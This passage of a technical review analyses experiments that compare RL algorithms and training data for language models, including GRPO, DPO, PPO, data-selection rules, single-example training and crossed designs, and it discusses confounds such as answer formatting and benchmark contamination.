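These 100 runs also concern preference training, and the differences among RL algorithms in the same study were much larger. A version of GRPO that averages the loss over tokens reached 58.0%. GSPO, which works with whole answers, reached 39.6%, and CISPO collapsed to 5.2%, although Li took both of those scores from an earlier checkpoint. Khatri and colleagues' preferred recipe uses a loss function also called CISPO. The conflicting results most likely come from differences in settings or implementation. Li used the same learning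 rate for every algorithm and the published default settings for the DPO versions, so the study shows how the algorithms perform without tuning.

The data were also not fully fixed across the broader categories. All methods used the same GSM8K problems, but the imitation runs had correct worked solutions, the DPO runs had pairs of the model's own answers, and GRPO generated new rollouts. The 10 points attributed to the type of training therefore include some effect of the data.

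Li found large differences between algorithms on GSM8K, but they nearly vanished on other tests. Models trained with five different methods scored from 38.7% (SimPO) to 58.0% (GRPO) on GSM8K, a range of 19.3 points. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the same five models scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly for tasks like those in the training data.

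A simpler explanation is that training on GSM8K had little effect on MATH whatever the algorithm, so the algorithms' scores couldn't differ much. The comparison doesn't report the model's MATH score before this training. It does report earlier scores on three tests of general reasoning, and no method changed their average by more than 0.3 points. Finding out whether the algorithms differ on competition problems would require training on such problems.

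### Do the differences fade in larger models?

The ranking of the methods changed with model size. Among the five methods that don't use new rollouts, SimPO went from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion. Imitating worked solutions went from first to last. Much of the reversal comes from how the test extracts answers, though Li attributes it to scale.

The main results use strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. Li also reports a flexible score, which accepts the right number in any suitable place in the text.

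| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible scoring, SimPO falls from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters, and the gap between the best and worst methods halves from 9.4 to 4.7 points. Imitation is still last, so the ranking does change with size, but SimPO rose to first mostly because it learned the format.

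Formatting distorts the effect of model size even more. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. Imitation raised its strict score by about 8 points but lowered its flexible score by about 19. With DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter model under strict scoring and 42 points higher under flexible scoring, so a large part of what Li counts as the effect of scale is the larger model's ability to follow the expected format.

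Another reason for caution is that all the models belong to one family. Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter model only with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full training and LoRA gave similar strict scores at 3 billion parameters, but those scores mostly measured formatting, so they are weak evidence that the two methods are equivalent. And Li ran no RL on the two larger models, so the reversal doesn't show how GRPO compares with other methods at that size.

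*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun et al., 2026) compares RL algorithms at three model sizes. The models planned trips by searching databases of flights, hotels and restaurants, and a plan counted as a success only if it met every requirement, such as the budget and room type. The models first learned to imitate a stronger model's successful plans, then trained with one of three RL methods on 1,000 new requests. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests.

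| Model size | Before RL | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| 3B | 12.2 | 48.2 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| 7B | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 58.3 |

ARPO starts extra attempts from points where the model is uncertain what to do next. ARPO and DAPO both helped the smallest model by about 7 points, but they had no advantage at 3 billion parameters and trailed GRPO by more than 4 points at 7 billion. Wu and colleagues conclude that more capable models have less need for elaborate methods to explore possible solutions. This is plausible, because a stronger model will more often succeed without them.

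The evidence for a trend is weak, however. Wu and colleagues report one score for each combination, with no repeated training runs. They also used a more detailed reward for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, after finding that GRPO worked best with that reward at that size. With the reward used for the smaller models, GRPO scored 58.9% on the largest model, so its lead over the other two algorithms is about as large as the effect of changing the reward.

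The three methods were also more alike than their names suggest. Wu and colleagues gave all of them DAPO's higher clipping limit and removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DAPO then differed mainly in filtering out groups with identical rewards, and unlike the original method, it did not draw new problems to replace them. This is a small difference in data policy, because GRPO already learns nothing from such groups. It is hard to see why the filter would add 7 points at the smallest size unless chance contributed.

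### Variants of RL and RL itself

Small differences among versions of GRPO are compatible with a large effect of GRPO itself. Similarly, a trial of twenty brands of the same painkiller might find no difference between them even if the painkiller works, because only a comparison with a group that takes no painkiller can show whether it does.

In the travel experiment, RL with the worst of the three methods raised the largest model's score by 38.6 points. Using the best method instead added another 4.5 points. Treating those 4.5 points as RL's whole contribution would miss most of the improvement.

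The 38.6 points can't be attributed to the algorithm alone either, because the RL stage also added 1,000 new requests and a lot of compute. To separate the algorithm's effect from that of the requests, Wu and colleagues would have needed another run in which the model imitated successful attempts at the same 1,000 requests. Chaudhry's experiment has this kind of control, and GRPO's advantage there was 8 to 11 points.

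Chaudhry also looked for the source of that advantage, starting with GRPO's filter, which keeps only problems with mixed results. Xiong and colleagues had found that this filter could explain GRPO's lead over plain Reinforce. But imitation scored 2.7 points lower when limited to those problems than with the full set. When Chaudhry instead repeated the imitation in three rounds, each time drawing new attempts from the latest model, it recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. More rounds might have recovered more, since GRPO draws new attempts at every step. The remaining gap may come partly from wrong attempts, which GRPO makes less likely and imitation ignores.

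The gain from RL depends heavily on what it is compared with. In Li's experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 26.8 points higher than the untrained model, but only 3.6 points higher than the same model trained to imitate correct worked solutions. The smallest model did slightly worse with GRPO than with imitation. On grade-school problems, training on good solutions can evidently provide much of the same gain as RL, though those solutions are additional data that somebody had to write.

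The starting model matters as well. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most attempts to apply RL to R1-Distill helped little, but that RL on base models helped a lot. Open Reasoner Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9% on 500 problems from MATH. R1-Distill, like Olmo 3, had already gained some of the benefit of RL by training on its teacher's answers. Several of the imitation models that generalised better than RL-trained ones in the same evaluation had also gained some of it this way.

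## Changing the RL data while the algorithm stays fixed

The reverse experiment keeps the base model and the algorithm fixed and changes the training data. A researcher can change the data policy while keeping the same pool of problems, or change the pool by adding, removing or replacing problems. Better problems may improve the model a lot even when a better data policy does not.

### Eleven rules for one pool of problems

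In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually careful comparison of 13 data policies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-base with GRPO on 15,000 problems, split equally among mathematics, logic and science. The policies were uniform sampling, eight rules that select or weight rollouts, a fixed equal mixture of the three subjects, and three rules that adjust the mixture during training. They ran each policy with the same 12 seeds and tested the models on 12 benchmarks, weighting the subjects equally in the final score.

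Uniform sampling raised the score by 7.76 points, from 42.01 to 49.77. The table shows how many points each rule added or subtracted. Mixing rules are compared with the fixed mixture, and the other rules with uniform sampling.

| Type | Rule | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Keep only problems with two or three of five rollouts correct | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Selection | Keep about half of each group, chosen so that rewards vary most | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
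| Selection | Keep the three rollouts with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Selection | Keep the half of the batch with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Weighting | Less weight on improbable tokens | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| Weighting | More weight on large advantages (power formula) | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| Weighting | More weight on large advantages (exponential formula) | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
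| Weighting | Double weight on rollouts with middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |
| Mixing | More problems from subjects with low rewards | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| Mixing | More from subjects with large advantages or few problems so far | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| Mixing | More from subjects where the reward is changing fastest | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

These are paired confidence intervals. For each seed, the researchers subtracted the control run's score from the score of the run with the rule, which cancels variation the seed causes in both runs. For the filter in the first row, the 12 differences averaged 0.08 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 12 gives a standard error of about 0.34, and the interval extends 2.2 standard errors on either side of the average. All 11 intervals include zero, so none of the rules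 reliably beat its control.

That limits how large a benefit the rules could plausibly have, but doesn't prove that they have no effect. The filter is unlikely to add more than about 0.8 points, a tenth of GRPO's own gain, while the widest interval extends to a benefit of 1.6 points. Stopping at three seeds would have been misleading, because keeping the largest advantages was the best selection rule at that point but fell below uniform sampling after 12.

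Even 12 seeds may not capture all the uncertainty. Uniform sampling and the fixed mixture are nominally the same treatment, since both take a third of the problems from each subject and use every rollout, but the uniform runs averaged 49.77 and the fixed-mixture runs 49.00. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, a 95% interval for that gap excludes zero. Liang and colleagues ran the mixing experiments as a separate campaign, so a difference in setup may have caused the gap. It is larger than the benefit of any rule in the table, and the best mixing rule still scored below uniform sampling.

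Liang and colleagues' experiment shows that discarding rollouts adds little to GRPO, but it doesn't test whether refilling the batch would help. GRPO already learns nothing from groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. Their filter also discards groups with one or four correct rollouts and, unlike DAPO's, doesn't draw replacements. These differences may explain why the results seem to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that a filter brought plain Reinforce level with GRPO, and with the gain that DAPO's developers reported from their filter.

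On Llama-3.1-8B-base, uniform GRPO gained 10.25 points, and again no rule was clearly better than the others. Doubling the weight on middling rewards gave the highest score, though it had made almost no difference on Qwen.

### Rankings that depend on the test

The choice of benchmarks can change which rule appears best. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in two ways using the same runs. One ranking used all 12 benchmarks, weighting each subject equally. The other used the average of five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, leaving out logic. The rank correlation between the two was −0.33, on a scale where 1 means the rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other.

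With only nine configurations, that figure could easily be due to chance, so it is poor evidence that rules that help with mathematics do harm elsewhere. The lack of agreement is still striking, because the two summaries share six benchmarks. Two other summaries, which kept all 12 benchmarks but weighted them differently, each correlated at 0.88 with the balanced ranking. The developer of a new data policy could therefore get a different winner by leaving out one subject, without rerunning any training.

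### Adding environments

Changing the pool has produced larger effects. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 RL environments by hand. Each is a program that generates problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or completing a Sudoku grid, and checks the answers. They set aside 50 environments for testing and trained each of four models on nested collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, with the same setup. For every model, larger collections led to better results on the 50 unseen environments.

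One environment can generate an unlimited number of problems, so the benefit of larger collections came from their variety. But Zeng and colleagues used only one collection of each size, so part of the difference between 1 environment and 4 may depend on which environments they picked. The test environments also came from the same suite as the training environments, and a larger collection is more likely to include one that closely resembles a test environment.

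The researchers also trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 RL problems. Training on the environments raised its score by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, whereas continued training on the original problems added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The continued run came from another team, so the two runs may have differed in more than their data.

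A better-controlled comparison started from a model that had not been trained with RL for reasoning and used the same training setup for both datasets. The environments beat DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, by about 2 points. Some of that lead probably comes from the coding and logic benchmarks, which DeepMath-103K doesn't cover. The two datasets gave similar results on the AIME exams.

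The environments also adjusted their difficulty, which is a data policy. Whenever the model solved at least 90% of the hardest current problems, the program began to generate harder ones. With 256 environments, all four models did worse when the range of difficulty was fixed, even though that range covered every level the adaptive runs had reached.

Liang and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because most of their rules work on rollouts the model has already generated, while Zeng and colleagues adjusted the problems before the model attempted them. Zeng and colleagues' method also makes the policy harder to separate from the pool, because no finite file could contain everything the generators might produce.

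### Replacing the problems

Another way to test the content of a pool is to replace it with a different pool of similar size. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trained models for abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. The paper is mainly about a new reward, but one of its controls used GRPO with a reward only for correct answers to compare a pool of abductive tasks with a pool of deductive and general reasoning tasks. Both pools used the same answer format and had a similar number of examples and RL budget.

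Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 43.9% on 11 unseen tasks. After training, it averaged 49.9% with the abductive pool and 43.2% with the generic one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 50.6% with the abductive pool and 45.1% with the generic one, the latter again slightly below its score before training. The same algorithm therefore produced a gain of several points or a small loss, depending on the training problems.

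Salimi and colleagues attribute the gain to abductive data in particular, but their results only partly support this. On Qwen3-4B, about 60% of the gap between the two pools comes from three long-context tasks, two of which are controls that don't require abduction. The abductive pool may have had another advantage, such as a better match with the model's level. Two pools of equal size can differ greatly in how many problems the model solves some of the time.

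### Small subsets

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, looked for the most useful part of a pool. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 mathematics problems using PPO and recorded how the reward on each problem changed from one pass to the next. They then scored each problem by how closely it followed the average:

s = 1 − Σ(r − r̄)² / Σ(1 − r̄)²

Here r is the problem's reward in a pass, r̄ is the average reward over all problems in that pass, and both sums run over the passes. A problem whose reward matches the average in every pass scores 1, and one that the model always solves scores 0. They kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 and trained the base model again on only those.

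| Training problems | Average on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5 |
| All 8,523 | 57.0 |
| 1,389 selected | 58.1 |
| 1,389 random | 49.4 |

Training on the selected problems gave an average score 1.1 points higher than training on the full pool, a small difference given that two of the tests have only 30 and 40 questions. This is consistent with the *DataFlex-RL* finding that selection adds little over uniform sampling from all the data. The selected problems beat a random subset by 8.7 points. But computing the scores used for selection requires training on the whole pool first, so the method can't help a laboratory decide which problems to buy.

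### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a pool of 1,209 problems that included the single problem raised that average to 35.9%.

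The best single problems weren't especially difficult. One is to find the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail, and the untrained model usually gets every step right except the last, a cube root. The dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong; the correct value is about 12.7. Wang and colleagues picked their first candidates using results from a run on the whole pool, but training on most of the other problems they tried also raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The main exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer and one that was too hard, which raised it by 18 and 9 points respectively.

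In this experiment, training on the sail problem alone raised the six-test average by 18.1 points, and adding the other 1,208 problems raised it by only 0.2 more. Even though the other problems added so little, the controls don't support crediting the algorithm with the whole gain. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for giving an answer in a readable format, correct or not, training on the sail problem raised MATH500 to 65.4%. The ordinary reward reached 72.8% with the same problem, so about 80% of the gain didn't depend on checking the answer. The format reward alone also produced most of the full pool's gain on MATH500.

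Some of the gain didn't require training. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution into the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an example. Its average on the six tests rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after RL on the same problem.

A single algebra problem can't teach a model geometry or number theory, but training on one raised this model's scores in every branch of mathematics on the test. The model must already have been able to solve many of the test problems, and the training made it do so more reliably. This is good evidence that the size of the RL dataset didn't cause the gain. The pretraining data still mattered, because they had to supply the ability.

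This result also doesn't hold equally for other models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 6.9 points from one problem and 11.7 from the full pool. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on one example works well mainly where the base model already has a high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On unfamiliar tasks it produces little learning, although ordinary RL with a full training set can still work. Such training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 42.6% on a set of logic puzzles.

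The choice of problem can still matter. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that, across a range of subjects, training on a single synthetic problem combining several sciences worked better than training on individual existing problems or larger datasets.

These results also cast doubt on the random baseline in *LIMR*. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on 16 random problems and reached 76.0% on MATH500, while *LIMR* reached only 66.0% with 1,389 random problems. The two studies used different problem pools, algorithms and settings. Some of the apparent advantage of careful selection may have come from a training setup that made poor use of the random subset.

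### Why a dataset has no fixed value

A dataset's value depends on the model being trained, because the difficulty of its problems does. In an invented example, a weaker model solves each problem in an easy dataset half the time and each problem in a hard dataset 1% of the time. For a stronger model, the rates are 98% and 50%. The table gives the share of groups that contain both correct and incorrect attempts, where each group is eight rollouts on one problem.

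| | Easy dataset | Hard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 99% | 8% |
| Stronger model | 15% | 99% |

The easy dataset was far better for the weaker model and far worse for the stronger one, so testing on either model alone would give a ranking that doesn't hold for the other.

The same reversal can happen within one run as the weaker model improves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) groups problems by their number of correct rollouts and notes that problems change groups during training. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base only on sorting problems from the two easiest levels, the share of useful problems eventually fell to zero and the model stopped improving. Wu, Wang and colleagues had the opposite trouble with logic puzzles, where some batches early in training contained no problem with mixed results.

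A claim that a dataset adds 5 points is therefore incomplete without the base model and the length of training. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a quality score for whole datasets, and even that score includes terms that adapt to model size. Pass rates alone aren't enough either, because difficulty seldom changes without other properties changing too. For example, the easy and mixed datasets in *Learning from Less* (2026) differ in several properties, such as graph size and how densely the points in a graph are connected.

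### Volume, repetition, format and overlap

A comparison of datasets can mislead even with the right base model. If one dataset is larger, its advantage may come from volume, so the usual check is to compare against a random subset of equal size. The amount of text used in each update also matters. Liang and colleagues compared their difficulty filter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that kept the same number of groups at random. The filter averaged 53.8 points over three seeds and the random version averaged 54.3, so choosing groups by difficulty brought no visible benefit.

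Repetition is harder to avoid, because a smaller pool means more passes over each problem in a run of the same length. It shows up as training accuracy near 100% while test scores level off or fall. In the single-problem runs, however, training accuracy levelled off within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising for more than a thousand. By step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained normal. A dataset comparison should report the number of passes as well as steps.

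Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B followed the required format, putting its final answer in a box, in only about 60% of its MATH500 responses. After training, it did so in nearly all of them. The untrained model's score stayed at about 36% even when Wang and colleagues had another language model look for the right answer anywhere in the response, so a strict grader missing correct answers doesn't fully explain the low score. Many of the untrained model's responses fell into repetition, which may have kept it from finishing. As the model learned the format, it also found more correct answers.

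The grader can also fail. Liang and colleagues discarded an earlier set of Llama results because their software had silently scored some mathematics tasks as zero.

Test-set overlap is the most serious confound, because a dataset that contains the test questions will look excellent. Liang and colleagues searched their 15,000 training problems for test questions and found no exact matches and no long passages with closely similar wording. Such a search can miss paraphrases, and it doesn't cover the pretraining data. When Wu, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it reproduced the rest exactly for 21% of the questions, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another warning sign is a gain on an old exam that shrinks on a newer one, as Hochlehnert and colleagues found with AIME.

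Examining only the finished model is less reliable. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's solutions become unusually similar on problems it practised during RL, which can reveal which problems were in the training data. But RL can hide earlier contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small model on test questions and then trained it with RL. Before RL, a standard detector ranked a contaminated question above a clean one about 91% of the time. After 280 steps of RL, the detector did little better than guessing, although the model's scores had risen.

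### Tracing the influence of single samples

All these experiments compare whole runs. Influence methods try to estimate what a single training sample contributed without repeating the run. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one for PPO. The method compares the direction in which a sample pushes the model's parameters with the direction that would improve a chosen target, such as expected reward. If the directions agree, the sample gets a positive score.

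Their method covers one round of training at a time, because a sample also affects the data that the model generates later. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to later rounds. It estimates how the final result would change if one use of a sample had never happened, by following the small change through every later update. In a simulated moon-landing game, some samples that looked harmful within their own round helped in the long run.

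The estimates are still rough. Liu and colleagues tested them on two simulated robots by removing groups of samples and retraining over two rounds. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.19 and 0.22, better than the 0.06 and 0.14 of an older method but far from 1. Even so, both teams improved training by filtering out samples scored as harmful.

Adding up such scores wouldn't give the data's share of a gain, because removal tests underestimate the influence of inputs that can replace one another. If nearly any problem in a pool can serve the same purpose, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, removing one changes little, so each has a measured influence close to zero.

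Influence scores can't measure the algorithm's contribution either, because they estimate only the effect of changing the samples while PPO stays fixed. They can even attribute the algorithm's mistakes to the data. In a simple grid game, Hu and colleagues found that many of the most harmful samples had advantages with the wrong sign, so PPO encouraged poor moves and discouraged good ones. These samples got negative scores even though the error was in PPO's estimate of how good each move was.

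## Changing data and algorithm together

To test whether the effect of the data depends on the algorithm, researchers need a crossed design, in which they train a model with each algorithm on each dataset. An experiment that changes only the data or only the algorithm can't show this.

For the hypothetical laboratory that adopts RLVR and buys environments, adding the separate effects of the two changes gives a predicted score of 24. The run with both changes scored 50, and nothing in the other three runs indicated that it would score so high.

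An incomplete grid can also produce shares above 100%. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examined how much RL results varied with the reward function, which a language model had written, and how much with the random seed of the training run. It first varied the seed under one reward function, then varied the reward function under one seed. On two tasks, this put the seed's share of the variation at 276% and 440%. Crossing five reward functions with five seeds gave more sensible estimates, but one run per combination was not enough to tell interaction from chance.

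### Seven model recipes and seven text collections

Millidge suggested testing his claim about data by training an old and a new architecture on old and new datasets, and said he would bet heavily that the data mattered more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest text is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest is UltraFineWeb, whose developers used far more sophisticated filtering.

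Patel and Han trained models on combinations of data and algorithm at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best model size each time. They couldn't fairly compare loss across models trained on different text, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions. The table gives the compute multipliers at 10^19 FLOP. The multiplier for both changes together is their annual figure compounded over six years.

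| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Total multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Newer model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much as the algorithm (12.0 divided by 3.7). Comparing the logarithms of the two multipliers is fairer because multipliers compound, and on that scale the effect of data is about 1.9 times as large.

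The combined figure is more surprising because the two gains would multiply to about 44 if they were independent in units of compute, but together they come to only about 15. If each separate multiplier was measured with the 2019 version of the other factor, adopting the newer recipe would reduce compute by only a further factor of 1.25 for someone who already had the newer data. Under the same assumption, data would account for 92% of the logarithmic gain if the data changed first and 52% if the recipe did. One possible reason is that newer recipes help more at larger scale. With the newer data, a model matches the 2019 combination using less than a tenth of the compute, and a better recipe may help little at that size.

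### How additive is 88%?

Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They fitted a model in which each score is an overall average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the data. The model explained 88% of the variance in scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

An additive model can explain most of the variance in scores even when data and algorithm interact strongly, so a good additive fit is weaker evidence against interaction than it seems. In a hypothetical 7 × 7 grid of datasets and training recipes, both ordered from oldest to newest, each score is the row number times the column number. Moving from the oldest data to the newest adds 6 points under the oldest recipe and 42 under the newest, which is a very large interaction. Yet the separate row and column effects account for 128 of the total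 variance of 144, so an additive model explains 89% of it.

The real grid may still be close to additive. Patel and Han ran one seed per combination, so the unexplained 12% includes noise as well as any interaction, and could be entirely noise. Repeating some of the combinations with different seeds would show how much scores vary by chance. But there was at least one sign that recipe and data can interact. Gradients spiked when Patel and Han trained their version of GPT-3's recipe on the Pile, which mixes web text with papers, code and legal documents.

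The Pile also shows how much the benchmarks matter. Models trained on it did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because patents and source code are little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Different text would have helped on a programming test.

The experiment was also small, and its largest budget was less than a thousandth of the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated progress up to 2023. Patel and Han think that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text. They used one tokenizer and one context length throughout, so their results exclude any gains from improving either. Most of the collections are selections from the same web crawl, so the grid provides little evidence about synthetic data or material written by experts.

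Their own main reservation is about the model recipes. They think research on models mattered less for saving compute than for making large amounts of it usable, by preventing training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming very slow. At 10^19 FLOP even the 2019 recipe trains without much trouble, so the results don't reflect the newer recipes' ability to complete large runs that the old one couldn't. In a grid at the scale of current frontier models, some combinations with old recipes might fail.

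### Ranking data and algorithms in preference training

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier crossed experiment using pairs of better and worse answers. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 already fine-tuned on example answers. They tried 14 preference datasets with DPO, then picked five and trained the model on each with both DPO and PPO. For PPO, they first trained a separate reward model on the same pairs, then used it to score the model's new answers.

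The model averaged 56.8 across six categories of tests before this training. The table gives its average afterwards and the difference between the algorithms in one category, truthfulness.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO | PPO minus DPO, truthfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | −2.0 |
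| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +2.2 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the choice of prompts for PPO. Their results on the average score fit that ranking. The best and worst datasets differ by 6.3 points under either algorithm, while PPO beats DPO by only 0.7 points on average. The data accounts for 96% of the variance in the ten scores, the algorithm for 3%, and interaction and noise together for 1%.

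Those shares depend on which datasets and algorithms the researchers compared. Training on Chatbot Arena left the model worse than it started, largely because of lower safety scores, and leaving that dataset out would reduce the gap between datasets to about 5 points. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports 175 pretraining runs covering every combination of seven amounts of Arabic text, five learning rates and five settings of weight decay, which keeps parameters small. There too, the amount of text accounts for much of the variance, at 96%. But the largest amount was 80 times the smallest, and the 96% attributed to the text includes all of its interaction with the learning rate.

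The interaction between dataset and algorithm is small in Ivison and colleagues' averages but larger in some individual categories. PPO reduced truthfulness by 8 points on Nectar and raised it by 2 on UltraFeedback, though changes in other categories mostly offset these differences. Someone who cared mainly about truthfulness would have good reason to choose the algorithm after the dataset.

The value of the prompts also depended on the reward model. With a large reward model, training on GSM8K's practice questions raised the score on that test from 46% to as much as 62%. With the smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, PPO training on those questions worked less well than training on UltraFeedback's general prompts, probably because the weaker reward model couldn't judge answers to unfamiliar questions.

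### Why RL can be less additive

Every pretraining recipe can learn something from any text, because the task is always to predict the next token. DPO and PPO can both use any set of preference pairs. But supervised fine-tuning can't learn from environments without demonstrations. When one of the methods can't use one of the datasets, the effects of data and algorithm almost inevitably interact.

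Problems that come with an answer key but no written solutions fall somewhere in between, because a model can at least imitate the answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared this imitation with training a model on solutions it writes itself. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it attempt every problem in a training set. When it failed a problem, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for a solution again. They then fine-tuned the original model on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model.

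On GSM8K, training on bare answers scored 5.8%, compared with 10.7% for STaR. On a set of common-sense questions, the scores were 60.0% and 72.5%. Bare answers were therefore usable data, though much less useful than solutions. STaR learned from only 29% of the GSM8K problems because the model never solved the rest. GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on simple addition.

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a crossed experiment. They trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K with and without its written solutions. Their methods included expert iteration, which is rejection sampling repeated over several rounds, and PPO with a reward only for a correct final answer, which is now called RLVR. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores in percent.

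| Method | Without written solutions | With written solutions | Gain from the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL or rejection sampling | 5 (examples in the prompt) | 41 (supervised fine-tuning) | 36 |
| Expert iteration | 31 | 48 | 17 |
| PPO | 32 | 44 | 12 |

PPO added 27 points without written solutions and 3 with them, while the solutions added 36 points without RL and 12 with it. The interaction is negative because RL and written solutions partly produce the same gains, so each adds much less when the other is already in place. In the invented laboratory, the interaction was positive because the new data were useless without the new method. The interaction between RLVR and data can therefore be negative or positive, depending on whether the data substitute for RL or are useful only with it.

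The difference between expert iteration and PPO is harder to interpret. PPO led by 1 point on GSM8K without written solutions, but expert iteration led by 14 points on SVAMP, another set of word problems. Expert iteration sampled up to 96 attempts per problem in each round and PPO sampled four at a time, so these settings may explain some of the differences. Havrilla and colleagues think all the methods they tried performed about equally well, because the models hardly explored beyond solutions they could already produce.

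### A 2026 grid with two methods

Chaudhry has since trained models with both GRPO and rejection sampling on each of three sets of problems. *Learning from Less* had found that GRPO was up to five times as sample-efficient when trained on problems of mixed difficulty as on easy ones. Before training any models, Chaudhry wrote down a test of whether only GRPO could benefit from mixed difficulty, which would mean that the effect of the data depends on the algorithm.

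Mixed difficulty raised the overall score by 4.4 points with GRPO and 3.7 points with rejection sampling. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 0.7 points. Its standard error, estimated from the variation across the three runs of each version, is about 2.4 points, so an interaction of several points in either direction remains possible.

On the 100 hardest test problems, GRPO scored 40.7% after training on easy problems and 58.0% after training on mixed ones, a gain of 17 points. The models trained with rejection sampling all scored between 23% and 30%, so mixed difficulty can't have added more than about 6 points for them. As with truthfulness in Ivison and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the data depended on the algorithm, which the average score doesn't show.

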